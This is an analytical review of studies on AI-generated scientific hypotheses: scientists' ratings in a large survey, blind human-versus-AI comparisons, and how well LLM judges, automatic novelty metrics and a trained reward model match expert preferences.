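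The evidence so far doesn't settle whether AI can reject an accepted idea. In July 2026, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, predicted that AI would surpass people at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and useful definitions. Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible. The proofs from that autumn support part of it. New definitions take longer to judge because their value depends on whether other mathematicians can use them.

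The sociologist of science Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, thinks that LLMs lack membership of a group. He argues that human intelligence belongs to communities more than to individual brains, just as English belongs to its speakers and no single person controls how it changes. Scientists at a frontier have to agree on new terms for things that nobody foresaw. An LLM learns from the language these groups produce but takes no part in making it.

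Collins argues that computers can make discoveries in closed domains, where people have already settled what exists and what counts as data. His example is BACON, a program from the 1980s whose developers said it had rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON worked with figures that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to decide which observations to trust. Collins also considers mathematics closed, along with much of molecular biology, which he calls "hypernormal" science.

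Part of this argument is weaker than it seems, because a community has to adopt any new term before it becomes part of the language, including one coined by a graduate student. If an AI model suggested a useful concept and scientists adopted it, the language would change whether or not anyone regarded the model as a colleague. Agents can also form their own groups, as the 936 AI scientists did, but few of their studies of continual learning introduced anything new, so putting agents in a group is not enough to produce new ideas.

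Collins's argument is stronger on deciding what counts as data. The agents in Zhang and Li's test faced this problem when the data in their files contradicted textbook knowledge, and they had to decide which to trust. In most of the runs in which they stuck with the textbook, they showed no sign of having considered the question.

Models might also lack curiosity, though it is unclear what would count as evidence. A curious scientist notices something odd and investigates it without being asked. The agents in Station, the simulated research community, chose their own directions, which looks like curiosity from the outside, but the one author who rated their extra ideas thought that most dwelt on minor details. An agent that investigates everything odd will waste most of its time, so a lack of judgment may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of curiosity. People can also supply the curiosity.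 Computer scientists, for example, had wondered about 3-SAT for decades before an AI model gave them an answer.

### Whether success in mathematics carries over

The most impressive examples of AI rejecting an idea come from mathematics and theoretical computer science, where answers are easy to check. Suppose one in a thousand of a model's ideas is correct. A program like Lean can reject the 999 faulty proofs using some computing time, and the remaining one may solve a famous problem. An economist with a thousand explanations of why borrowers repay might manage to test five of them in a decade, so the same model would be almost useless in economics unless it could also identify which five were worth testing.

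Success should carry over best to parts of empirical science where ideas can be checked quickly and reliably. Collins himself mentions protein folding, where computers have done work that won a Nobel Prize. Simulations and automated laboratories could bring other subjects closer to having such checks, but a simulation can only refute ideas that conflict with the assumptions its programmers built in. If those assumptions are the accepted ideas that need rejecting, its results will support them.

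Refuting an idea is also less clear-cut in empirical science than in mathematics, and faster experiments would not change that. A single counterexample refutes a mathematical conjecture, but an unexpected experimental result may mean that the accepted idea is false, that the instrument was faulty, that the sample was too small, or that some other factor affected the result. An agent would therefore do poor science if it abandoned a theory after every unexpected result, just as it would if it never abandoned one.

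Twice in the nineteenth century, astronomers had to decide whether to keep Newton's theory of gravity when a planet did not move as it predicted. For Uranus, Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that spot. In 1859 he used the same reasoning for Mercury and proposed unseen matter near the Sun, perhaps another planet. Astronomers searched for decades and found nothing, because the fault lay in Newton's theory, as Einstein showed in 1915. Le Verrier could not have worked out from the data alone in 1859 whether a new planet or a new theory of gravity would explain Mercury's motion.

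## What scientists thought of the AI hypotheses

Bao and colleagues asked the scientists whose papers supplied the puzzles to judge the quality of the AI hypotheses, but did not test any of them through laboratory work or fieldwork. The scientists' opinion was lukewarm. In the pilot study, 241 of 400 said the ideas were at least acceptable. In the main survey, average ratings were near the middle of the scale in every field.

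An average rating near the middle is hard to interpret because the same scientists might have rated a colleague's ideas about the same or much higher. Most of the analysis is therefore about which AI hypotheses each scientist preferred and which scientists were least willing to pursue any of them.

### Separating preferences from generosity

Some people rate everything highly. Suppose a strict economist rates the probability of five hypotheses about loan repayment as 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, and a generous one rates them 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8. The generous economist will probably also give higher ratings for willingness to pursue them. If the team pooled the ten ratings, probability would seem to have a large effect on willingness, but part of that pattern would come from the generous economist's habit of giving high ratings.

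To avoid this, Bao and colleagues split every rating into the scientist's own average and the distance of the rating from that average. The two economists have different averages, 3 and 7, but the same distances: −1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The team then used regression, a method for estimating how an outcome changes with several factors at once:

$$W_{ij} = \beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k\,(x_{ijk}-\bar{x}_{ik}) + \sum_k \gamma_k\,\bar{x}_{ik} + \delta \cdot z_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

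Here $W_{ij}$ is scientist $i$'s willingness to pursue hypothesis $j$. The $x_{ijk}$ are the hypothesis's scores on four factors $k$: novelty, feasibility, probability, and similarity to the scientist's own hypotheses, with similarity measured using embeddings. $\bar{x}_{ik}$ is the scientist's average score on factor $k$, $z_i$ covers seniority, field and earlier AI use, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is what the other terms don't explain. The $\beta_k$ show how a scientist chooses among the five hypotheses they rated, and the $\gamma_k$ account for differences in how generously scientists rate.

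The team also ran a version that gives every scientist a separate baseline, and the $\beta_k$ hardly changed. This supports the result less than it seems to, because the two methods have to give the same answer on the same data. A scientist's distances from their own average always add up to zero, so they are unrelated to anything that stays the same for that scientist, such as field or generosity.

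The willingness scale seems to have had seven or eight points, while the other ratings used nine. In another check, the team used a model that estimates a cut-off between each possible answer and the next. Judging from the fit statistics, this model estimated 19 or 20 numbers. Thirteen of these are for the factors, which leaves six or seven cut-offs, enough for seven or eight answers. A coefficient of 0.31 therefore means about a third of a point on this scale.

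### What made a hypothesis attractive

| Factor | Coefficient | Standard error | Coefficient divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, per point | 0.31 | 0.006 | about 52 |
| Feasibility, per point | 0.13 | 0.006 | about 22 |
| Novelty, per point | 0.12 | 0.006 | about 20 |
| Similarity, per 1.0 of cosine similarity | 1.28 | 0.120 | about 11 |

Probability mattered most of the three ratings. A hypothesis rated one point less probable than another had to be rated about two and a half points more novel to be equally attractive. Bao and colleagues conclude that scientists "discount novelty" and avoid risk. The novelty coefficient is positive, though, so scientists tended to prefer the more novel of two equally probable and feasible hypotheses.

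The wording of the survey also makes it hard to measure attitudes to risk. Its instructions describe a probable hypothesis as intuitive, and its rating guide reserves a 1 for a hypothesis that is incoherent, logically flawed and very likely false. An economist who turns down a hypothesis with a 1 may be doing so because it makes no sense, not because it is risky. To measure risk aversion, the survey would have needed hypotheses that all made sense but had different chances of being true.

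The willingness ratings are ambiguous too, because the wording of the question let scientists also use them to judge a hypothesis's overall quality. A scientist who admired a hypothesis but lacked the equipment to test it could reasonably have rated it high or low.

Probability had a slightly larger effect in biology and medicine, where each point added about 0.33, than in social science, where it added 0.27. The team suggests this is because failed experiments cost more in the life sciences. Experiments can also be expensive in chemistry, where the figure was 0.29. That is not clearly different from social science, but there were too few chemists to rule out a gap as large as biology's.

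The factors in the table leave most of the variation in scientists' willingness unexplained. They account for about 30% of it in the version with a separate baseline for each scientist. The rest could come from things the survey did not cover, such as whether the scientist had suitable data or thought the question mattered.

### Why similarity is not the strongest factor

Bao and colleagues call similarity "the strongest single driver of adoption", but its coefficient (1.28) can't be compared directly with the one for probability (0.31) because they have different units. The probability coefficient is for one point on a nine-point scale, while the similarity coefficient is for a rise of 1.0 in cosine similarity, the difference between two unrelated directions and two identical ones. All five hypotheses answer the same puzzle, so they will never differ by that much. A more realistic rise of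 0.1 in similarity adds only about 0.13 to willingness, while one point of probability adds 0.31.

A fair comparison depends on how much each factor typically varies among a scientist's five hypotheses. The standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in each estimate, indicate this roughly, because they are larger for factors that vary less. Dividing each coefficient by its standard error therefore removes the units and gives an approximate ranking. By this measure, probability matters about five times as much as similarity, which ranks last of the four.

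That ranking holds the other ratings fixed, but similarity also affects them. Scientists rated more similar hypotheses as more probable, more feasible and less novel, with coefficients of 3.42, 2.29 and −3.15. A rise of 0.1 in similarity is associated with about 0.34 more probability, 0.23 more feasibility and 0.32 less novelty. These changes add about 0.10 to willingness, which gives similarity a clear but modest total effect of about 0.23.

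The authors treat scientists' preference for similar ideas as a bias. It could be one, but it may also have other explanations. An economist who has studied social pressure in loan groups already has the contacts and data to test another hypothesis about social pressure, so the similar hypothesis is easier to pursue. Embeddings also mostly capture subject matter, so a hypothesis with low similarity may be about something the scientist doesn't study.

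Another explanation is the survey's instructions, which stated that some hypotheses might be reworded ideas from the scientists' own papers, even though the rating pages described every hypothesis as AI-generated. A scientist who found a hypothesis familiar may have taken it for their own idea, which the data in their paper had probably supported.

The analysis also assumes that willingness rises steadily with similarity. It should fall at some point, because scientists gain little from writing a new paper about a hypothesis they have just published. They may therefore prefer moderate similarity, which a single coefficient can't show.

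### Senior scientists and social scientists

Senior scientists were less willing to pursue AI hypotheses than junior scientists who gave them the same quality ratings. The team mainly measured seniority by a scientist's rank within their field in citations per year, from 0 for the least cited to 1 for the most cited. The most cited scientists were 0.16 less willing than the least cited, about half the effect of one point of probability. The effect was weaker for publications per year (−0.10) and academic age (−0.04 for each unit of its natural logarithm), so a scientist 30 years into a career was about 0.07 less willing than one with 5 years' experience.

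The August abstract misleadingly calls senior researchers "the harshest critics". Seniority had no clear effect on how scientists rated the hypotheses for novelty, feasibility or probability, though senior researchers were less inclined than junior ones to work on them.

Bao and colleagues attribute this to dislike. A simpler possibility is that senior scientists have more projects than they can finish. A doctoral student looking for a topic may welcome a decent suggestion from any source, while a professor with ten unfinished papers may turn down a good one even from a close colleague. The survey had no question about how willing scientists would be to pursue a human's idea, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

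Nearly all the effect of seniority came from social science. When the team let the effect differ by field, the most cited social scientists were 0.51 less willing than the least cited. The gap was 0.12 in medicine, 0.07 in chemistry and 0.06 in biology. Going by the reported standard errors, none of these three gaps is clearly different from zero, so the results give little support to the authors' statement that senior scientists in every field are more sceptical.

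Social scientists were also the least willing overall. At equal rated quality, willingness was 0.12 higher in biology, 0.16 higher in chemistry and 0.23 higher in medicine than in social science. But among the least cited scientists, willingness did not differ significantly between fields, so the low willingness in social science seems to come mostly from its highly cited members.

Medical scientists were more willing and had the most earlier papers involving AI, but earlier AI use did not predict willingness once the other factors were in the model. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect in either direction. It also counts only AI use that appears in a scientist's papers, so it could miss a doctor who asks a chatbot for ideas every day.

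AI hypotheses in social science also received the lowest marks for novelty, feasibility and probability. The paper suggests that LLMs do worst in fields where theories keep changing and researchers disagree about how to interpret their subject. On this view, a model that reproduces the typical pattern in its training data has no consensus to reproduce in such fields.

This explanation is plausible, but the breakdown of respondents makes it less convincing. More than half of the social scientists had written papers in psychology, mostly social or cognitive psychology. Economics accounted for 1.6% and general sociology for 1.3%. Many cognitive psychologists run controlled experiments with agreed methods, so they are poorly suited to support a claim about contested fields. If disagreement is the cause, ratings should be lower in sociology than in cognitive psychology. The team could check this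 with its subtopic labels, although the number of sociologists would be small.

Social scientists might instead be stricter markers, or their subjects might be harder for anyone to study. Economists can rarely change a bank's lending rules, so a hypothesis about joint liability may get a low mark for feasibility whether an AI or an expert proposed it. The paper argues that the quality ratings are fair because seniority did not affect them, but social scientists could be stricter than other scientists at every level of seniority.

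The August abstract calls senior scientists' scepticism "well-earned", citing the low ratings in social science. But the regression compares scientists who gave the same quality ratings, so low ratings cannot explain why senior social scientists were less willing than junior ones. The senior scientists may have seen a weakness that the three ratings did not measure. For example, a hypothesis can be new, testable and probably true but too trivial to be worth a year's work, and experienced researchers may be quicker to notice this.

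### The missing human ideas

The survey cannot show that AI hypotheses are worse than human ones, because scientists rated no human hypotheses. An economist who gave five AI hypotheses an average of 5 for novelty might have given another economist's hypotheses a 4 or a 7. The paper's claim that LLMs "falter most" in social science has the same problem, because human hypotheses might also have received their lowest ratings there.

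The scientists also knew that AI had written the hypotheses. The invitation email inaccurately described the mixed reactions in the pilot. It attributed the favourable reactions to "some" scientists, when 60% had been at least content. But it probably overstated how much they liked the ideas, since many may have found them only acceptable.

A simple change would improve the design. The team could ask a second economist to answer the loan puzzle from the same short text that the models received, mix those answers with the AI's, and send them all to the author without labels. The author's own hypotheses would make a poor comparison, because the author would recognise them. But the survey covered thousands of papers, so recruiting enough scientists to write the answers would be expensive.

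### Blind comparisons of human and AI ideas

An earlier, smaller study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, compared human and AI ideas in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Experts in the field wrote some of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, wrote the others. Other experts scored each idea from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it.

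The AI ideas scored 0.94 points higher for novelty and 0.73 higher for excitement in an analysis that counted each reviewer once. They scored 0.29 lower for feasibility, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and their 0.24 advantage in overall score was not significant either. When a person picked out the best AI ideas, the overall advantage rose to 0.66, which was significant. Even a 2024 model could therefore impress experts with written ideas, at least in a field close to its developers' own.

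In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to test whether the ideas worked. Each researcher received a randomly chosen human or AI idea on a topic they had selected. They had three months to carry it out and write a short paper on the results, and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the dataset but not the central method. A new group of 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

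| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures, and ended up lower. It is less certain that the AI ideas were worse. With only 19 human and 24 AI ideas, none of the final differences was significant when the team counted each idea once. When the team counted each of the 181 reviews separately, the human ideas scored significantly higher on several measures, including overall score. But four or five reviews of the same project are not independent, because a single failed experiment can lower all of them.

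Differences in effort could have contributed. Researchers spent about 113 hours carrying out each human idea, compared with 94 hours for each AI idea. However, reviewers gave the two groups the same average score for code quality and nearly the same score for faithfulness to the original idea. The ban on changing the central method may have mattered more. A researcher who finds a flaw in an idea would normally try to fix it, and AI ideas might benefit more from this if they have more flaws. The study measured how good the ideas were as written, and a good researcher might have been able to improve them.

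Si and colleagues also found that an idea's score before the work was done was usually a poor guide to its score afterwards. Among AI ideas, those rated more exciting beforehand even tended to score somewhat lower on excitement afterwards. The Chicago ratings are all first impressions, so they may be poor guides too. An economist who gives a loan hypothesis an 8 for probability has not seen what happens when a lender changes its contracts. Some of the AI hypotheses that scientists rejected might have turned out well if tested.

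Blind comparisons from 2026 covered other parts of research. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) started with eight project ideas from human experts. For each idea, a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher who worked on the topic wrote a one-page plan, and so did each of three AI models from 2024 and 2025. Four experienced researchers reviewed the 32 plans without being told which were AI-written. They gave the human plans an average of 3.52 out of 5 and the AI plans 3.51.

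Although the average scores were nearly tied, the human plan beat the average AI plan in five of the eight projects. A few weak human plans, including one on black holes that scored only 2.4, pulled down the human average. The AI's apparent success therefore depended partly on how much effort the humans had made. With so few projects, the study could also have missed a difference of several tenths of a point.

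Although the labels were hidden, reviewers correctly identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones, using clues such as overly neat structure, missing citations and suspiciously round timelines. Any prejudice against AI could therefore have affected the scores, though less than in the Chicago survey, where every scientist knew the source. A blind version of that survey would have the same problem, since scientists who have read many chatbot answers may recognise another one.

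In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) studied the more common situation in which people and AI work together. Thirty-five student teams, some working with AI and others without it, wrote one-page proposals on problems in language processing and machine learning, then revised them a week later. Human reviewers found no significant difference in quality between the two groups' proposals, and revision improved both.

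The two kinds of team worked on the same research question in only one of 20 cases, so differences in the difficulty of the questions could have hidden an advantage for either. The study also compares help from AI with help from another person, so it does not show that AI adds nothing to what one student could do alone. Students who worked with AI rated it as more helpful than they had expected, but said it saved them less time than they had expected.

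## Whether software can judge scientific ideas

Expert judgment is slow and expensive, so developers often use an LLM judge, an LLM prompted to score or compare ideas. Several findings in earlier sections depend on such judges, including the rigour and novelty scores of the 936 AI scientists' studies. Bao and colleagues could use the scientists' ratings from the Chicago survey to check how far to trust these judges.

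### Scores from three LLM judges

The team tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research as judges. Each model rated the hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability, using the same definitions and nine-point scales as the scientists. In some runs, the prompt also included the scientist's own hypotheses to indicate that person's point of view.

No judge's scores had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' scores on any of the three ratings, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly in step and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The Deep Research judge did best, and probability was the easiest rating to match. Adding the scientist's own hypotheses helped in most settings, but it made the Deep Research judge less accurate on novelty. Bao and colleagues suggest that the papers this judge found online conflicted with the scientist's view of what counts as new.

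A correlation $r$ is easier to interpret as the chance that two raters put a random pair of hypotheses in the same order. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, that chance is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

For $r = 0.35$ this gives about 61%, where guessing would give 50%.

Part of the shortfall arises because some scientists rate more generously than others. The correlation pools everyone's ratings, so a judge that has no information about who rates generously can't match their scores, however well it assesses hypotheses.

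The judges' scores also bunched in the upper middle of the scale, while scientists routinely used the extremes. When the team told the judges to give a 1 or a 9 where a hypothesis deserved it, the standard deviation of their scores rose by only 0.33 points. Bunching hid differences between hypotheses because the judges could give only whole numbers. Three hypotheses that merited 5.9, 6.0 and 6.1 would all get a 6, whereas a judge that could use decimals could still rank them correctly.

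Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, found similar bunching with 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Reviewers had scored the papers for novelty, and Schopf and Färber converted the scores to a scale from 1 to 5. The LLM judges avoided the lowest score and mostly gave a 3 or a 4. That is a reasonable guess, because the reviewers also gave 61% of the ideas a 3 or a 4, but they gave another 27% a 1 or a 2.

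The judges gave reasons much like the reviewers' but different scores, so a sensible explanation is little evidence that the score beside it is right. Some difference in scores was to be expected, because the reviewers had read whole papers, while the judges saw only a summary of each idea and the titles and abstracts of related work.

### A preference for AI-written ideas

In the later abstract, Bao and colleagues add that LLM judges favour AI-written hypotheses for novelty. The survey can't show whether this preference is a mistake, because the scientists rated no human hypotheses. AI ideas might be more novel, as blind reviewers judged them to be in the 2024 study of language-processing ideas.

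In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) had LLM judges and experts assess the same material. They used LLMs to infer the research questions behind each of 746 well-cited computer science papers. Other models read the earlier work that a paper built on and wrote five questions of their own. LLM judges then scored all the questions from 0 to 3 on originality, whether they addressed a gap in the literature, and how non-obvious they were.

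The LLM judges gave the model-written questions high scores for novelty and preferred them to the questions from the papers. The preference grew when a judge saw all the questions together. Experts in the field, however, preferred the questions from the papers. The experts agreed with one another 60% of the time, but their agreement with the LLM judges fell as low as 22%. Random answers would usually match the experts' more often than that, so the LLM judges seem to have favored something the experts disliked.

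The design exaggerates the judges' preference because it compares the highest-scoring of five model questions with a single question from the paper, giving the models five chances to win. But this can't explain why experts and judges disagreed about the same questions. A preference for LLM prose can't explain much of the disagreement either, because an LLM also worded the questions from the papers.

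The experts found many of the models' questions narrow or tied too closely to one source. For the loan puzzle, such a question might be whether a result from one lender's records holds when loans under $50 are excluded. That question may well be new, but it is too narrow to support a research programme. When Sinhahajari and colleagues had the judges score narrowness explicitly, the results fitted the experts' opinions about which questions were obvious. So a judge can detect at least part of the problem, but only if its prompt mentions narrowness.

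### Choosing the better of two hypotheses

Comparing hypotheses rated by the same scientist avoids the problem that some scientists rate more generously than others. Bao and colleagues set aside 5,000 pairs in which a scientist had rated one hypothesis higher than the other, and counted how often each judge agreed with the scientist. In one test, the judge scored the hypotheses separately and the higher score won. In the other, the judge read both and named the better one.

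| Judge | Method | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Separate scores | 30% | 36% | 43% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Separate scores | 41% | 40% | 48% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | Separate scores | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Direct choice | 53% | 58% | 60% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Direct choice | 55% | 56% | 60% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | Direct choice | 61% | 59% | 61% |

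A coin would get 50%, so Gemini's 30% looks worse than useless. The likely cause is the rule for ties. If a judge gives both hypotheses a 6, the pair counts as an error, because the scientist did have a preference. For a judge that ties on a share $t$ of the pairs and is right on a share $a$ of the rest,

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-t)\,a$$

If Gemini tied on half of the pairs and was right on 60% of the others, it would score 30%. Guessing at random on the tied pairs would raise that to 55%, close to the 53% it got when it had to choose. Bao and colleagues don't report how many pairs tied, but they also attribute the low figures to judges giving both hypotheses similar, middling scores. The figures therefore aren't evidence that the judges prefer the wrong hypotheses.

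Leaving ties out has the opposite fault, because a judge that ties on every hard pair is then scored only on the easy ones. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) left ties out. In that paper, GPT-5.1 agreed with human annotators about originality in 43 of 60 judgments, and a second model, trained to predict citations, agreed with them about likely impact in 46 of 60. Counting each tie as half a point would be fairer than either rule.

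Bao and colleagues discount the better results from having judges choose directly between two hypotheses. The judges' answers shifted when the team swapped the order of the hypotheses, or asked whether B is worse than A instead of whether A is better than B. The researchers suspect that the gains come from the prompt's design rather than an ability to evaluate ideas.

The instability is a defect, and a scientist shouldn't rely on one answer about one pair. But it is a poor explanation for an accuracy of 61%. A judge that always chose the hypothesis on the left would be right half the time if the better one was equally often on either side, so order effects like this pull accuracy towards 50%. They would inflate it only if the published figures came from the highest-scoring of several wordings, and Bao and colleagues give no figures for the others.

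A judge's bias toward one position is also easy to remedy by asking about each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Suppose a judge responds to the content of 80% of pairs, gets 65% of those right, and picks the left-hand hypothesis in the remaining 20%. Its overall accuracy is 62%. It will contradict itself on that 20% when the order is reversed, so a person can review those pairs and use the judge's answers for the rest.

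### Automatic measures of novelty

Bao and colleagues also tested simpler software that measures how far a hypothesis departs from the context and puzzle:

- Semantic distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the embedding of the hypothesis and that of the context and puzzle.
- Two-word and three-word novelty measure how few of the short word sequences in the two texts are the same.
- Cross-entropy measures how surprising the words of the hypothesis are, given how often each one appears in the context and puzzle.
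- Conditional perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the hypothesis after reading the context and puzzle.
- The inference measure uses a model that estimates whether one text follows from another or contradicts it, and counts a hypothesis as more novel the less it follows.
- GraphEval-GNN links similar hypotheses in a network and predicts how scientists would rate each one, partly from its neighbours.

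All of them picked the more novel hypothesis in a pair about as often as guessing would.

Apart from GraphEval-GNN, these measures compare a hypothesis with a few sentences of background, whereas a scientist compares it with everything they have read. "Members repay because they dread gossip at the market" contains words that are not in the loan context, so a word-based measure rates it as novel, although economists have long written about social pressure in loan groups. "Joint liability has no effect on repayment" scores low because nearly all its words are already in that context. A program that used such a measure to select novel ideas would tend to discard null hypotheses. The inference measure is the exception, since it treats a contradiction as a sign of novelty.

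In the cross-entropy calculation, a word that makes up 1% of the context adds 4.6 to the total before averaging, and a word that never appears there adds 18.4, whether it names a new concept or is an ordinary word like "whereas". In practice, the measure mostly counts words that are missing from the context.

The team measured perplexity by averaging results from four language models. Those results correlated strongly with one another (0.84 to 0.94) but hardly at all with the scientists' ratings.

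GraphEval-GNN had a better chance, because the team trained it on some of the scientists' ratings. It sorts hypotheses into four classes of novelty, from "reject" to "spotlight". But the team scored each hypothesis by adding up the probabilities of the top three classes, so one certain to land in the second-lowest class would get the same score as one certain to land in the highest. This discards much of what the method had learned, so its poor result may be partly due to how the team used it.

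### Training a model on scientists' ratings

A reward model is trained on human preferences to score text. Developers mostly use reward models to train chatbots to give answers people like. Three leading reward models scored between 47% and 55% on the Chicago pairs, which is unsurprising because an answer people like need not be a novel hypothesis.

Bao and colleagues trained their own model, starting from Alibaba's open Qwen3-14B. They again used only pairs of hypotheses rated by the same scientist. The five hypotheses each scientist rated make ten possible pairs, but training on all ten led the model to memorize them. It got nearly 90% of the training pairs right but less than 60% of new ones. The team therefore kept only the four pairs of adjacent hypotheses in each scientist's ranking, and dropped ties.

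For each pair and each rating, training tries to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - \lambda m), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the model's score for the hypothesis the scientist preferred minus its score for the other, $m$ is the gap between the scientist's two ratings, and $\lambda$ sets how much that gap matters. Without the $\lambda m$ term, this is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to compute scores from pairwise comparisons.

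Suppose an economist rates the probability of two hypotheses, giving 7 to the one that borrowers fear losing their neighbours' respect and 5 to the one about members working in different trades, so $m = 2$. The model scores them 1.5 and 0.7, so $\Delta = 0.8$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss is $-\log \sigma(-0.2) \approx 0.80$, compared with $-\log \sigma(0.8) \approx 0.37$ without the margin. The model ranks the hypotheses in the same order as the economist, but the margin raises the loss because the model's scores are too close together when the economist saw a clear difference.

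The margin didn't help everywhere. The best setting of $\lambda$ was 1 for biology and social science, 0.1 for chemistry and 0 for medicine.

The team trained one general model on all fields and a separate model for each field, then tested both kinds on new pairs from each field.

| Field | Model | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Field-specific | 69% | 62% | 67% |
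| Biology | General | 63% | 57% | 64% |
| Social science | Field-specific | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Social science | General | 63% | 62% | 64% |
| Medicine | Field-specific | 67% | 60% | 66% |
| Medicine | General | 62% | 66% | 68% |
| Chemistry | Field-specific | 60% | 48% | 62% |
| Chemistry | General | 63% | 59% | 68% |

The main text reports field-specific results only for biology and social science, which had the most data. Bao and colleagues take the advantage of the models for those two fields as a sign that each field has its own taste and that software can learn it.

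The further claim that the model learned three separate qualities is less clear. A version trained only on probability ratings picked the more *novel* hypothesis in 62% of biology pairs, almost as often as the general model. It may have learned to recognise something that raises several ratings at once, such as a clear and specific statement. But a version trained only on novelty picked the more probable hypothesis just 49% of the time, so this overlap can't fully explain the results.

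According to the August abstract, the reward model "beats SOTA [state-of-the-art] models by up to 27%". Bao and colleagues don't show how they got this number, but it is almost certainly a relative gain in accuracy, not a rise of 27 percentage points. The biology model averages 66% over the three ratings, and the best general-purpose reward model averages 52%. The difference is 14 percentage points, which is 27% of 52.

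The biology model's lead depends even more on which judge it is compared with. The Deep Research judge averaged 60% when it chose directly, which cuts the lead to about 6 points, or 9%. Even that comparison isn't quite like for like, because the biology model was tested only on biology pairs and the prompt for direct choices left out the scientist's own hypotheses, which the reward model always received.

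Those hypotheses are useful because scientists rate ideas like their own as more probable and less novel. A rough calculation from the regression estimates suggests that a program ranking hypotheses by this similarity alone would be right about 55% of the time on novelty and on probability. That is well below 69%, but the similarity could explain some of the lead over a judge that was not given those hypotheses.

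### The comparison with human reviewers

No model could match scientists' preferences perfectly, because people disagree about ideas. To find a realistic standard, Bao and colleagues measured how often peer reviewers agree. They found 61.0% agreement in reviews of 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences between 2017 and 2025. They conclude that their reward models exceed this level and that existing automatic judges do not.

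The 61% is lower than the agreement between two people who have read the same two papers. To compare papers X and Y, the team checks whether the paper with the higher score from its first reviewer also has the higher score from its second. But X and Y usually have different first reviewers, so any given reviewer may not have read both papers. If X gets a generous first reviewer and Y a strict one, X can score higher even if everyone who read both would prefer Y.

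The reward model's task is easier in this respect because it predicts the preferences of one person who has read both hypotheses. Bao and colleagues recognise the problem and describe 61% as a minimum that any reliable model should exceed. Exceeding such a minimum is much less impressive than exceeding human agreement.

The description also does not specify how ties are counted when the second reviewers give X and Y equal scores. If ties count as disagreement, they lowered the human figure as well as Gemini's.

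Other estimates vary widely. *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas*, an article about the 2024 study of language-processing ideas, reports that human judges were 56.1% consistent and the best LLM judge 53.3%. Human consistency was 66% for papers submitted to NeurIPS and 71.9% for those submitted to ICLR, both large machine-learning conferences. The Chicago biology model's average of 66% would be higher than the human figure for language-processing ideas, equal to the NeurIPS figure and lower than the ICLR figure.

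The benchmark may be too demanding in one way. Conference submissions range from hopeless to excellent, and reviewers see finished results. The reward model had to choose between hypotheses that answered the same puzzle and were adjacent in a scientist's ranking, often perhaps only a point apart. Two biologists might well agree on fewer than 61% of such pairs.

Even at face value, the 61% doesn't support the claim for every field. Neither chemistry model reached it on feasibility, and the general model got only 57% on feasibility in biology. The team also chose Qwen3-14B over other base models because it did best on test data, at about 61%, which may have slightly inflated its score. The Deep Research judge matched the benchmark on novelty and probability when it chose directly, so the statement that "existing automated evaluators do not" clear it is only narrowly true.

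A better standard would be easy to collect because most preprints have several authors. The team could ask a co-author to rate the same five hypotheses and count how often the two authors agree.

### Newer judges

The three Chicago software judges date from 2025. Research from 2026 suggests that newer judges come close to experts on some tasks, partly because experts agree so little with each other.

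In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts and several LLM judges scored 50 research proposals written by nine AI systems. The two experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.56. The three best LLM judges' scores correlated with the experts' average at between 0.51 and 0.59, and *IdeaScientist* concludes that LLM judges are a reasonable substitute for experts.

That comparison favours the judges slightly. An average of two people is less erratic than either person, so it is easier to match. If any two experts correlate at $r$, a third expert would correlate with the average of the first two at

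$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{(1+r)/2}}$$

For $r = 0.56$ this is 0.63, a little above the best judge's 0.59, but with only 50 proposals the difference could easily be due to chance.

*Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) checks a novelty judge against experts' ratings of 98 ideas and acknowledges this advantage. It also cites the Agentic Reviewer project, which found a correlation of 0.41 between human reviewers and 0.42 between an LLM and a human.

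A judge may also favour ideas from its own family of models. *IdeaScientist* measured this bias too, and found it negligible in Qwen3.6-27B and larger in a Claude judge, though the Claude judge agreed most closely with the consensus of all the judges. A developer who uses one company's model to write ideas should probably use another company's to score them.

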